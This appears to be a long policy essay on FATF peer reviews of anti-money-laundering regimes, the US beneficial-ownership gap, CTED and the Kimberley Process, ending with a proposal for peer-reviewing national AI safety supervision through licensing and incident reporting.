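FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) gave the United States good ratings on most outcomes. Four were high, including those for asset recovery and for prosecuting terrorist financing. The only low rating was on Immediate Outcome 5, because "serious gaps" in American law kept the authorities from quickly finding out who really owned a company.

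Congress then passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. Two months later the FATF raised the country's rating on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

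The improvement ended in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from ownership reporting. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that foreign businesses must still disclose their non-American owners.

The assessors visited in March 2026, when the exemption was already in force. They estimated that Congress's law was originally meant to cover 32 million companies and that the narrower rule covers about 11,667 foreign ones a year, according to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes the report at length. The assessors also found that nobody was checking the information companies submitted. The FATF rated Outcome 5 low again and Recommendation 24 partially compliant.

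| United States | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 8 | 9 |
| Outcomes rated moderate | 2 | 0 |
| Outcomes rated low | 1 | 2 |
| Recommendations rated below largely compliant | 10 | 10 |

The second low rating in 2026 was on Outcome 4, which covers businesses outside finance. American lawyers, accountants, estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering. The 2016 report already criticised this, but Outcome 4 came out as moderate under the older method's blended ratings.

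Reviewers trying to please the United States are unlikely to have given it these two ratings, though they might still have been generous elsewhere. ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports 6,441 convictions for money laundering between 2021 and 2025, and more than $18 billion in recovered assets. That is about 1,290 convictions a year, roughly the same as in 2016. A country as large as the United States will produce large totals even if it catches only a small share of its launderers.

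The cases that ABC Color picks out from the report also show an advantage of being powerful. TD Bank belongs to a Canadian group, Julius Baer is Swiss and the cement company Lafarge is French. All three paid large sums to the American authorities, including about $3.1 billion from TD Bank. International banks need access to dollars, so the United States can punish foreign firms that a small country could not reach. Counting such cases isn't favouritism by the assessors, but a small country with equally diligent prosecutors would have fewer to show.

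### Asking for an anonymous company

The low rating for company ownership has some independent support. International standards require firms that set up companies for others to establish who their customers are. In *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015) tested whether firms would break this rule. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and emailed 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States.

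The researchers randomly varied the emails. Some mentioned the law or offered extra money, and others made the customer look like a corrupt official or a financier of terrorism. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in OECD countries, according to the team's own summary, AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) found that firms in developing countries also complied better than OECD firms. Tax-haven firms also responded to a reminder of international law. This might be because foreign governments had pressed tax havens about these rules for years and put less pressure on one another.

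The experiment took place in 2011 and 2012, and its results agree with a rating that the FATF gave four years later by a completely different method. It can't show whether the FATF ranked other countries fairly, because outside the United States the researchers wrote to only about ten firms per country on average, too few to judge most countries individually. American firms were also unusual in that their own law didn't require them to ask for identification, so their answers reflect American legislation more than how law-abiding the firms were.

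Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) report that a second round in 2020 and 2021 brought the total to more than 12,000 requests. That is enough that researchers could compare the results for at least the larger countries with those countries' ratings on Outcome 5.

### Favours to allies

Even if assessors treat every state alike, the governments that debate their drafts might not. The best evidence on this comes from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments make recommendations on the human rights record of every UN member. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but that governments under review were more likely to accept criticism from a partner than from a state with weaker ties to them.

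This kind of favouritism would help powerful states even if nobody feared them, since they tend to have many partners. It may be weaker in the FATF, where governments debate a draft that assessors have written against fixed criteria, than in the human rights review, where each government decides what to raise and how harshly.

Terman and Voeten could do their study because the UN publishes who recommended what. The FATF doesn't publish who argued for which rating. MONEYVAL's minutes name the speakers, so a researcher could at least check whether delegations there support their allies more often than they support other countries.

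### Which large economies reach the grey list?

From 2010 to 2020, the FATF put 65 countries and territories on its grey list or blacklist. None of them belonged to the G7, and 28 ranked in the bottom half of the world by economic output. The grey list has included some members of the G20, a wider group of large economies, such as Argentina and Turkey. The FATF added South Africa in February 2023, as Financial Institutions News reported.

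By February 2026 the grey list had 22 entries, all listed in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). None was a G20 country or an FATF member in its own right. Wealth alone evidently does not keep a jurisdiction off the list, since Kuwait, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands were on it. The FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June, according to US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). It made no additions in October.

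Comparing the British Virgin Islands with the United States raises a fair question about the FATF's consistency. The islands are a well-known place to register a company, and in the experiment tax havens as a group did better than OECD countries. But a listing can rest on many failings other than company ownership, and the experiment was fourteen years old when the islands were listed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the FATF was unfair.

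Some large economies have come close to stricter monitoring. In 2016 the United States was partially compliant on two of the six core Recommendations, and three would have meant referral to the ICRG. Canada's 2026 evaluation left it in regular follow-up, although some in the industry had expected worse after recent penalties against its banks. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that Canada was rated moderate on five outcomes and partially compliant on four Recommendations. One more of either would have put it in enhanced follow-up. Without the draft ratings, outsiders can't tell whether Canada avoided this by negotiating better ratings or because its compliance was better than critics believed.

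The United States was far from referral on its 2026 outcomes, since only two were weak and the FATF's tests require at least six. It went into enhanced follow-up instead, with three years to carry out its roadmap, which includes ending the exemption for American owners.

### The tests that members rejected

The FATF's tests mainly count how many things a country does badly, so a country with one very serious gap can avoid referral if it does most other things well. Giles Thomson, who led the British delegation at the time, complained that the FATF had no "real hook" to make such countries act. He was thinking partly of large countries that did not regulate all lawyers or estate agents and showed no sign of doing so. Thomson has since become the FATF's president, and his first plenary as president adopted the 2026 report on the United States.

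In 2019 the FATF began a strategic review of its procedures. One proposal was to send any country rated low on even one outcome to the ICRG, and to put it on the grey list if it had not solved the problem within a year. At least at first, this rule would have applied only to FATF members. The United States would have qualified because its 2016 report rated it low on company ownership. Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia would have qualified too.

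The United Kingdom and several regional bodies supported the proposal, but other members blocked it. An anonymous official familiar with the talks thought their reasons sounded self-interested, though that is one person's view. There were also respectable reasons to object, because a single rating can rest on a debatable judgement and a listing can do a lot of damage.

A second proposal would have added Recommendations 24 and 25, on who owns companies and trusts, to the six core ones. A country with weak ratings on any three of the eight would then have gone to the ICRG. The United States had weak ratings on four of them in 2016. Some delegations worried that a longer list would make the original six seem less important, and this proposal also failed.

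The FATF did tighten one test, by lowering the number of weak technical ratings that leads to referral from 20 to 15. The change doesn't affect the United States, which had ten such ratings in both evaluations. It mostly affects countries that are weak in many areas.

It is hard to say what grey-listing the United States would achieve. Many of the banks that react to a listing are American or depend on dollars, and they could hardly cut back their dealings with the United States as they do with Haiti. A listing would still embarrass the American government and make it easier for officials from rich countries to ask poorer ones for reforms. According to another person involved in the review, developing countries often ask why none of the rich ones are on the list.

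### Unable or unwilling?

Unequal results alone don't prove bias. The least developed countries do badly on most outcomes, but a government with few trained investigators or bank supervisors would do badly even if its assessors were impartial. The size test also keeps many small, poor countries out of active review.

The shell-company experiment helps to separate ability from willingness. Asking a customer for a passport costs very little, and firms in developing countries did better at it than firms in the OECD, so poverty doesn't explain which firms failed. Poverty explains weak results in complex financial investigations much better, because those need specialists and years of work.

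The United States could collect information on who owns domestic companies but has chosen not to. Before the exemption, the Treasury had received about 15 million reports from these companies, and it now plans to delete the information on American owners. Its reasons include privacy and the risk of a data breach, which a government is entitled to weigh.

The gap may also matter more to other countries than many failings in a small economy would. The United States had more than five million company formation filings in 2025, according to the Turkish news report *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor*. Any of the resulting companies could hold money from abroad.

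The FATF's thresholds are therefore more lenient towards a capable state that refuses to do one important thing than towards a state that is too weak to do many things. The FATF has begun to address the problem for weak states. In October 2026 its plenary agreed to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. These are supposed to put the reforms with the greatest effect first.

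### Starting a case and stopping one

Powerful states can also get the FATF to act against others. In June 2018 the FATF put Pakistan on the grey list after the United States nominated it, without waiting for an evaluation. As of early 2023, no other nomination had led to a listing. Pakistan cracked down on people who financed terrorism, made many other reforms and left the list in October 2022. The United States' concern seems to have been genuine, but a small country would have found it much harder to persuade the plenary.

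Russia's case shows how much the decision rule matters when a state is powerful. The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023 (FATF, 2026), a year to the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In practice, it takes three or four objecting members to stop an FATF decision, so Russia could not block the suspension alone, and friendly members did not stop it.

The FATF suspended Russia in response to the war, so the suspension doesn't show that it had assessed Russia's financial controls strictly. Russia must still apply the standards and remains an active member of the regional body for Eurasia. By the end of October 2026, the FATF had not put Russia on the grey list or the blacklist.

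In the Kimberley Process, Russia's critics could not even get a debate on its war in Ukraine. Before the November 2022 plenary in Botswana, governments asked the chair for a formal discussion of what the war meant for the scheme. Engineering News' *World Diamond Council proposal breaks Kimberley Process ratification impasse* reports that several countries, which it does not name, objected, and that this was enough to keep the discussion off the agenda. The two sides then argued for hours over whether the official record should mention the refusal, and settled on wording the World Diamond Council had proposed.

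Zimbabwe, a much weaker state than Russia, had to accept review missions, a monitor and limits on its exports. Power may partly explain the difference, but the cases weren't alike. Zimbabwe's failing diamond controls were clearly within the scheme's remit, whereas the request about Russia concerned a war by a government, which the definition of conflict diamonds doesn't cover.

### The Security Council's permanent members

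CTED's desk assessments cover the five permanent members of the Security Council like every other state, but those five have permanent seats on the committee that CTED answers to. Elected members sit on it for only two years, and most states have no seat at any given time. The five can also veto CTED's renewal, so its staff have an obvious reason to be careful with them.

This doesn't prove that CTED is more lenient with them, because without public reports outsiders can't compare what it wrote about France with what it wrote about Kenya. The FATF's reports fill part of the gap. They show, for example, that American courts convicted 104 people of financing terrorism between 2021 and 2025, and how the FATF judged that record. But the FATF doesn't rate border control or safe haven, so on those subjects the public has only the permanent members' own accounts and whatever CTED chooses to announce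 about a visit.

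## Do reviews change national laws and enforcement?

FATF reviews very probably lead governments to pass laws. They also seem to lead authorities to detect more money laundering, but nobody has shown that they reduce it. There is much less evidence on CTED and the Kimberley Process.

### Laws against terrorist financing

The best-known evidence on laws comes from *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse that examines laws making it a crime to finance terrorists. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had one. Many governments passed such laws after the September 11 attacks, but the laws had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had what Morse considers a strong law. About six years later, more than 100 did.

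The FATF began publishing its current lists in February 2010. Morse compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. After five years, almost all the listed countries had one, as did about 25% of the unlisted ones. She also describes listed countries as eight times more likely to adopt such a law. That figure presumably compares the chances at any given moment, because over the five years listed countries were only about four times as likely to have adopted one.

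Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes the effect of the FATF's list mainly to banks. Regulators expect banks to check risky customers more closely, but there is no agreed way to measure how risky a country is, so banks use the list in their risk models. Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher costs. Local banks, which usually resist regulation, start lobbying for stricter laws so that their country can leave the list. Some senior politicians had not heard of the FATF until their bankers warned them. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also pressed for reform.

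Morse found that governments acted fastest where banks do a lot of business abroad, as we would expect if banks are the reason governments act. But her cases also show other pressures. Turkey, an FATF member, changed its law after the FATF threatened both to list it and to suspend its membership.

In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) dispute Morse's finding that listing reduces international bank lending. That finding was based on only ten countries, and it disappeared when Case-Ruchala and Nance included all the listed countries. Other researchers have found that listing does reduce flows of money, so the question remains open.

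Even if Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, Morse's finding about laws could still hold. A government may legislate because it expects foreign banks to pull out, whether or not they actually would. But a threat that depends on this expectation could weaken if governments noticed that listed countries were suffering little harm.

### Would these countries have legislated anyway?

The FATF doesn't choose countries for its list at random, so listed and unlisted countries differ in ways that could also affect their laws. In 2009, about 20% of the countries that the FATF never listed already had a strong law on terrorist financing, while none of the countries it later listed did. Countries without such a law had more room to improve, and some might have passed one even if the FATF had not listed them.

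Still, the listed countries started behind and overtook the others. It's hard to explain that by their governments being keener on reform, because a keen government could use the time before listing to fix its problems and stay off the list. The listed countries were presumably the slower ones, which would make listing look less effective than it was.

The choice of law matters more, because the FATF treats the offence of terrorist financing as one of its six core Recommendations. Lacking a proper law therefore contributes to a country being listed, and the country normally has to pass one to get off the list. This makes Morse's result strong evidence that governments do what the FATF requires for removal, but much weaker evidence that they improve anything else. Unlisted countries had less reason to hurry, and Germany and Brazil took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some countries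 on the list.

Governments also act before a review begins. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) covers its previous round of evaluations, the fourth. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived. For more than half, it was their first. A study that counted changes only from the visit onwards would miss these, but the FATF can't be credited with every earlier reform, because governments had planned some of them for other reasons.

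*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) avoids part of this problem by studying evaluations instead of listings. The FATF sets the order of evaluations at the start of a round and mostly follows the order of the previous one, so a country's turn has little to do with the state of its economy or politics that year.

With the technical ratings converted to a scale from 1 to 4, the average score rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points between an evaluation and the follow-up about three years later. It rose by only 0.07 over the roughly seven years between that follow-up and the next evaluation. So governments seem to improve their laws mainly while the FATF is checking on them.

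The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. During follow-up, countries ask for new ratings on the points where they have improved. The next evaluation covers everything again under a revised standard, so a country can keep improving its laws and still see little gain in its ratings.

### Better laws than results

The FATF's stocktake covered 120 countries with evaluations published by the end of 2021. On average, 76% of technical ratings were compliant or largely compliant, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% of effectiveness ratings were substantial or high. On company ownership, 52% of countries had adequate rules but only 9% got good results.

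The table gives the share of countries with a substantial or high rating on some of the outcomes.

| Outcome | FATF members | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding risks and coordinating policy | 82% | 19% |
| Using financial intelligence | 58% | 18% |
| Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% |
| Confiscating criminal assets | 39% | 12% |
| Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | 71% | 25% |

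A lack of legal powers explains little of this. All 59 countries in the sample allowed courts to confiscate criminal assets, but few seemed to make it a priority. Authorities that did pursue laundering mostly investigated people who had laundered the proceeds of their own crimes. These cases tend to be simpler and involve less money than cases against professionals who launder for others.

The comparison between laws and results is a little unfair because the FATF's technical figures include upgrades countries received during follow-up, while the effectiveness ratings all date from the original evaluation. On Recommendation 1, which covers risk assessment, follow-up raised the share of countries with a good rating by 24 percentage points. If every Recommendation had gained that much, the original technical figure would have been about 52%, still 31 points above the effectiveness figure.

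Laws have probably improved further since then. *About the FATF*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis, cites the FATF's latest annual report as showing technical compliance above 75% in all major areas of its work. The best new evidence on effectiveness comes from the current round, which covers few countries so far.

Belgium, Malaysia, Canada and the United States together received 139 good technical ratings out of 160 (87%) and 23 good effectiveness ratings out of 44 (52%). The averages for FATF members in the stocktake were 85% and 43%. The comparison is rough, because four countries can't establish a trend and the FATF has changed what some outcomes cover, but the gap between technical and effectiveness ratings clearly hasn't closed.

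Canada is typical in having improved its laws more than its enforcement. Legal 500 reports that it had 11 weak technical ratings in 2016 and four in 2026, but the FATF still wants it to prosecute and convict more money launderers. Progress on laws isn't guaranteed either, as the American exemption from company-ownership reporting shows.

### Do the authorities catch more launderers?

Fracassi and colleagues also tested whether evaluations affect enforcement. They matched each evaluated country with five others that had similar incomes, populations and earlier ratings but no evaluation at around the same time. They then compared the countries from two years before the report to four years after it.

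Detected money-laundering cases rose by about 31% in the evaluated countries relative to the others, and the increase built up steadily. This is the best available evidence that reviews change enforcement as well as laws. It also fits what happened in Germany, where banks' reports of suspicious transactions more than tripled after assessors criticised how few there were.

But some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, since the FATF expects governments to keep good statistics. The count also doesn't separate professional launderers from thieves who paid stolen cash into their own accounts. And a 31% rise can be small in absolute terms, such as from 20 cases a year to about 26.

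The FATF's listing process can also put direct pressure on countries to enforce their laws. Côte d'Ivoire's action plan covered investigations as well as laws, and allAfrica reports that the country increased investigations and prosecutions for laundering and terrorist financing before it left the grey list in October 2026. The effect on enforcement will be easier to judge in a few years, when nobody is checking the plan.

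### Why nobody can tell whether there is less laundering

Successful launderers leave no record of their crime, so every estimate of the total amount laundered is rough. In 1998 the International Monetary Fund put it at 2 to 5% of the world's economic output, a figure people still cite. Laundering could fall by a quarter, from 4% to 3% of output, and still be within that range. Estimates of the share of illicit money that authorities intercept vary elevenfold, from 0.1 to 1.1%.

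Crime statistics don't solve the problem, because better controls can both deter crime and uncover a larger share of it. Suppose that criminals in a country launder money 100,000 times a year and the police detect 1% of these cases, or 1,000. A reform then cuts laundering to 80,000 cases and raises the detection rate to 1.5%. The police now record 1,200 cases, 20% more than before, even though laundering has fallen by 20%.

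Criminals can also move their money to a neighbouring country with weaker controls. The reformed country's figures would then improve even though total laundering had not changed.

In one of the most ambitious studies so far, Fracassi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at the crimes that produce the money. They found no measurable effect on corruption, fraud or human trafficking in the four years after an evaluation, or on drug prices, overdoses or drug treatment. They warn against concluding that the controls don't work, because the data are poor and criminals may take longer than four years to adapt. That warning is fair, but they still found no sign of the reduction in crime that the system is meant to produce.

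Terrorism is somewhat easier to study because attacks are visible. Morse reports that countries have fewer and less deadly attacks after they adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing. She notes that the law may not be the cause. A government worried enough to pass one is probably also spending more on police and intelligence.

### CTED and a duty it shares with the FATF

CTED's impact is even harder to measure without public ratings or reports. Its global surveys did not show whether a visit had led a state to adopt a measure, and by late 2025 CTED had not released its review of its own impact.

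Morse's figures are an indirect test of whether reviews change national laws. Resolution 1373 had required every state to criminalise terrorist financing since 2001, and CTED had been visiting states since 2005, but by 2009 only about 20 countries had a strong law. Most of the others passed theirs after the FATF began publishing its list, even though the FATF's rules are not binding.

This suggests that a binding duty and a confidential review achieved less than a public list. The resolution probably still helped by prompting many of the weaker early laws, which gave governments something to amend later, and CTED's advice may have helped them do it. Some governments also needed a few years to draft a proper law.

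Practice lags behind the law here too. In the FATF's stocktake, only 40% of countries had actually used financial sanctions to freeze terrorists' assets.

A researcher could compare the states that CTED has visited with those it hasn't, but the comparison would have its own selection problem. The CTC chooses which states to visit, and each government has to agree. The visited states may therefore be those most willing to improve, or those with the most serious problems.

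### The Kimberley Process and the end of the wars

Almost every country in the Kimberley Process has a law on rough diamonds, because it can't join without one. The trade ban on outsiders explains these laws more than the reviews do. Evidence that the reviews themselves change laws or enforcement comes mostly from individual cases. Ghana agreed to repair its controls in 2006 under the threat of further inspection, and Liberia brought in foreign advisers to carry out a review team's recommendations. But in Brazil a report by campaigners prompted the reforms, and Zimbabwe waited for the criticism to pass.

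Rebels now sell far fewer diamonds than they did in the 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much the Kimberley Process contributed, because the main wars ended at about the time it began. Those in Angola and Sierra Leone were over by the spring of 2002, and the scheme came into force in January 2003. Liberia's war ended that August. The scheme can't have ended the first two wars, although UN embargoes on the rebels' diamonds may have helped.

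Peace also explains much of the growth in Sierra Leone's official exports, since a government that regains its diamond fields will export more under almost any system. The Kimberley Process may have made it harder for new rebel groups to pay for a war with diamonds, but showing this would require knowing which wars would have started without it.

The Central African Republic is a better test because the war there began while the Kimberley Process was running. Suspending the country may have lowered the price the rebels got for their diamonds, but it did not stop the trade.

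Researchers could still do a modest study of the reviews by checking whether the gap between a country's recorded exports and its customers' recorded imports narrows after a visit. That would show whether visits improve the paperwork, but not whether they reduce smuggling.

### Laws for show

A government that wants to satisfy reviewers with the least effort can pass the law and do little else. The FATF complains of a "tick box" approach, in which countries adopt rules without caring about results. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states meet the FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering, but that leaks have repeatedly shown how little some banks do to prevent it. Records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed its staff helping clients to hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. In field experiments, banks often failed to check customers as the law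 required, and some of the worst results were in wealthy countries.

Some governments may also see little reason to do more. Morse gives the example of Fiji, whose government might reasonably ask why it needs elaborate laws against crimes that are rare there. A small country in that position could pass the laws to protect its banks' access to the international financial system and then leave them unused, which would be sensible for the country and perhaps harmless.

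The FATF's stocktake also gives the main counterargument, that many governments have not had time. A country that finishes its first risk assessment a few months before the assessors arrive can't yet have retrained its police or changed what its banks do. New institutions do appear, even if slowly. The Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units, grew from 13 members in 1995 to 165 in 2020. Even an unused law has some value, because a country often can't extradite a suspect for an act that is not a crime under its own law.

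Too little time to comply is a good explanation for poor results on the newer duties, but not on the oldest ones. The FATF has asked countries to prosecute money laundering since 1990, and three decades later only 32% of its own members did it well. These long-standing members should have done better if time was all they needed. The figure for other countries was 1%, probably more because they lacked trained investigators and prosecutors than because they were only pretending to comply. Someone looking only at the ratings can't tell these causes apart.

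The 31% rise in detected cases is some evidence that reforms are not purely for show. But the data cover only four years, and a government might keep up a show of reform for that long because the FATF is still following its progress.

### How to tell the difference

The two explanations predict different patterns over a longer period. If governments act for show, inspections and prosecutions should increase as a visit approaches and fall once follow-up ends, and the new agencies should have few staff and small budgets. If institutions just need time, enforcement should keep growing as the law gets older, even in years when no visit is due.

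Researchers would need yearly figures for at least a full cycle between evaluations. Besides the number of cases, they would need to count convictions of professional launderers, assets actually confiscated, inspections of high-risk businesses and investigators employed. Governments supply all these figures, so an independent check would help. The researchers who posed as customers wanting anonymous companies could repeat their emails before and after a country's evaluation, and the firms would not know they were being tested.

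The FATF's size test could provide a fair comparison group. Among countries that are neither FATF members nor high-income, one with a money supply just below the $10 billion threshold can have ratings as poor as one just above it but face much less risk of being listed. Governments can hardly shrink their money supply to avoid a review, so countries just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be fairly similar.

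The threshold was $5 billion at the time of the 2022 stocktake. When the FATF raised it, countries between the old and new thresholds no longer faced much of the threat. If they then cut back their enforcement while slightly larger countries did not, that would be good evidence that they had been acting mainly for the reviewers. Few countries are in this group, and the special treatment of the least developed ones complicates the comparison, so only a large difference would be convincing.

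## What would a peer review of national AI safety obligations examine?

A peer review would examine the national authority that supervises AI developers. Assessors would ask whether the authority has the power to make companies test their most capable models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, and whether it uses that power in practice. No such review exists yet. It would also need rules to check compliance against, and as of late 2026 no AI safety obligation binds every state.

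### Which duties exist in late 2026

The closest thing to a general treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch treaty record. Only the European Union had ratified it. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, as eucrim explains. The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, including three by members.

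Even if the convention were in force, it would leave governments considerable choice in how they deal with private companies, which develop most of the leading models. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised only to take "other appropriate measures".

A conference of the parties would interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out, but it could not impose sanctions, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The article reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far works mostly as a signal. Governments gained a reputation for supporting AI regulation when they signed, so they may see little reason to hurry with the remaining steps.

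The EU's AI Act is much more specific. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission enforces these duties itself, so a peer review of them would have to examine the Commission more than the member states' governments. Foreign developers have to comply if they offer their models in the EU, but the Act puts no duty on foreign governments.

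The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it, but neither supervises states. China has founded a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that the organization had 38 founding states by November. None of the original 29 signatories belonged to the G7 or the EU. A Russian summary of the agreement, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, lists tasks such as sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and joint research, but no inspections.

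The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House statement uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should also help the two countries share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

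After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, so an assessor would have no text to check either government against.

A review would therefore have to start with a new standard, probably among a few willing states. The FATF's rules began that way too.

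### Certifying countries instead of companies

The idea of applying the FATF's approach to AI comes largely from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. The twelve authors were mostly academics, and two worked for Microsoft. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving governments to supervise the companies on their territory. The organization would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and whether its authorities could enforce them. They suggested judging this partly by a fixed set of outcomes, modelled on the FATF's 11 Immediate Outcomes.

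They also drew on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of air safety and publishes the results. If the United States finds that a country's oversight falls short of international standards, it can bar that country's airlines. Even a well-run airline can therefore lose its American routes, which gives it a reason to lobby for better government oversight. Banks in grey-listed countries have pressed for stricter laws for much the same reason.

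For AI, Trager and colleagues sketched three kinds of licence that each certified country would have to require:

- Developers would need one for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a figure regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. They would describe the model and its training data in advance, and they or outside testers would assess its risks.
- Companies that train such models would need one for themselves, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
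- Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need one too. They would have to account for the chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report anyone training a frontier model.

The paper's most original suggestion is to make trade bans a condition of certification. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips. Governments usually find it hard to agree on punishing a violator, but under this rule the punishment would already be in each country's law, and governments would have to agree in order to prevent it. Similarly, Kimberley Process participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

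But AI models, unlike diamonds, don't pass through customs. An importer of accounting software may not know which models the software's programmers used, and a customs officer won't. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods. It also warns that a strict agreement would be harder to launch and could unravel if a few large markets left.

OpenAI's leaders had suggested a different model that year, in which an agency would inspect AI projects directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Trager and colleagues objected that inspectors might spread the secrets they were supposed to protect, and that referring violations to the Security Council would be slow and political.

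*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new bodies, is generally sceptical of such analogies. It warns that people who cite organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing institutions, and the United States has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This is a strong objection to a nuclear-style agency, but a weaker one to certification, which could start without a treaty, as the FATF did.

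The same review cites the researcher Roberts, who argues that the UN's climate panel built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments, while scientists agree much less about some of AI's risks. This doubt may be more serious for certification. Assessors can check whether a bank kept its records for five years, but they would find it much harder to decide whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were good enough, because experts disagree about that too.

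The proposal also assumed that countries with leading AI companies would soon regulate them, probably through licences and liability. The EU has partly done this. In the United States, a certifier would have little federal licensing law to assess, and President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA.

### Powers and results

An FATF team assesses whether a country's supervisors would find dirty money in its banks, rather than searching the banks itself. AI assessors would likewise leave the testing of models to the supervisor and examine what it asked for, what it received and what it did next. A visiting team could not repeat months of technical tests in two weeks, and even trying would require access to the developer's secrets.

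A good rating would show that a government was overseeing its developers properly, but not that their models were safe, because a diligent supervisor can still miss a dangerous model. Similarly, good FATF ratings don't show that a country has little money laundering.

The FATF's division between technical compliance and effectiveness would suit AI well. A first version could cover three duties.

| What developers must do | Technical compliance: the supervisor's powers | Effectiveness: signs that the powers work |
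|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | It can demand tests, send in outside testers and delay a release | Test results have led companies to change or postpone releases |
| Report serious incidents | The law defines an incident, sets a deadline and penalises silence | The supervisor hears of incidents from the company before it reads about them |
| Protect models from theft and misuse | It can inspect security and order repairs | Companies fix the weaknesses it finds, and later simulated attacks fail |

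Some of this evidence would be ambiguous. If a supervisor has never delayed a release, it may be timid, or the companies may have fixed every problem before asking for approval. Assessors would have to read the case files to find out which.

### One outcome, written out

Incident reporting is a good example because assessors can partly check it from outside. In the FATF's style, the outcome might read: "Developers report serious incidents promptly, and the supervisor uses the reports to prevent similar ones." Serious incidents could include the theft of a model, or a model breaking into computers without permission.

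The core issues would be whether developers recognise and report such incidents in time, whether the supervisor investigates them, whether companies then remove the cause, and whether other developers and governments receive a warning. An assessor would request:

- a list of all reports for the past two years, with the dates on which the company discovered the incident and reported it;
- the complete files on a sample of cases, which the assessor would choose;
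- a list of incidents that the supervisor first learned about from journalists, researchers or foreign governments;
- orders and penalties, including any for late reports;
- the number of technical staff and what access they have to companies' records;
- warnings sent abroad, and the recipients' opinion of how useful they were.

The team would also interview the companies' safety staff, outside researchers and the victims of past incidents, without the supervisor in the room.

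Suppose developers in one country filed 40 incident reports in two years. Over the same period, outsiders uncovered ten serious incidents at the same companies, only four of which the companies had reported to the supervisor. If those ten were typical, companies were reporting about 40% of their incidents, and there were about 100 in total. The true total might well be higher, because a company is more likely to report an incident it expects to become public anyway. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they would show that the 40 reports didn't prove the reporting system was working.

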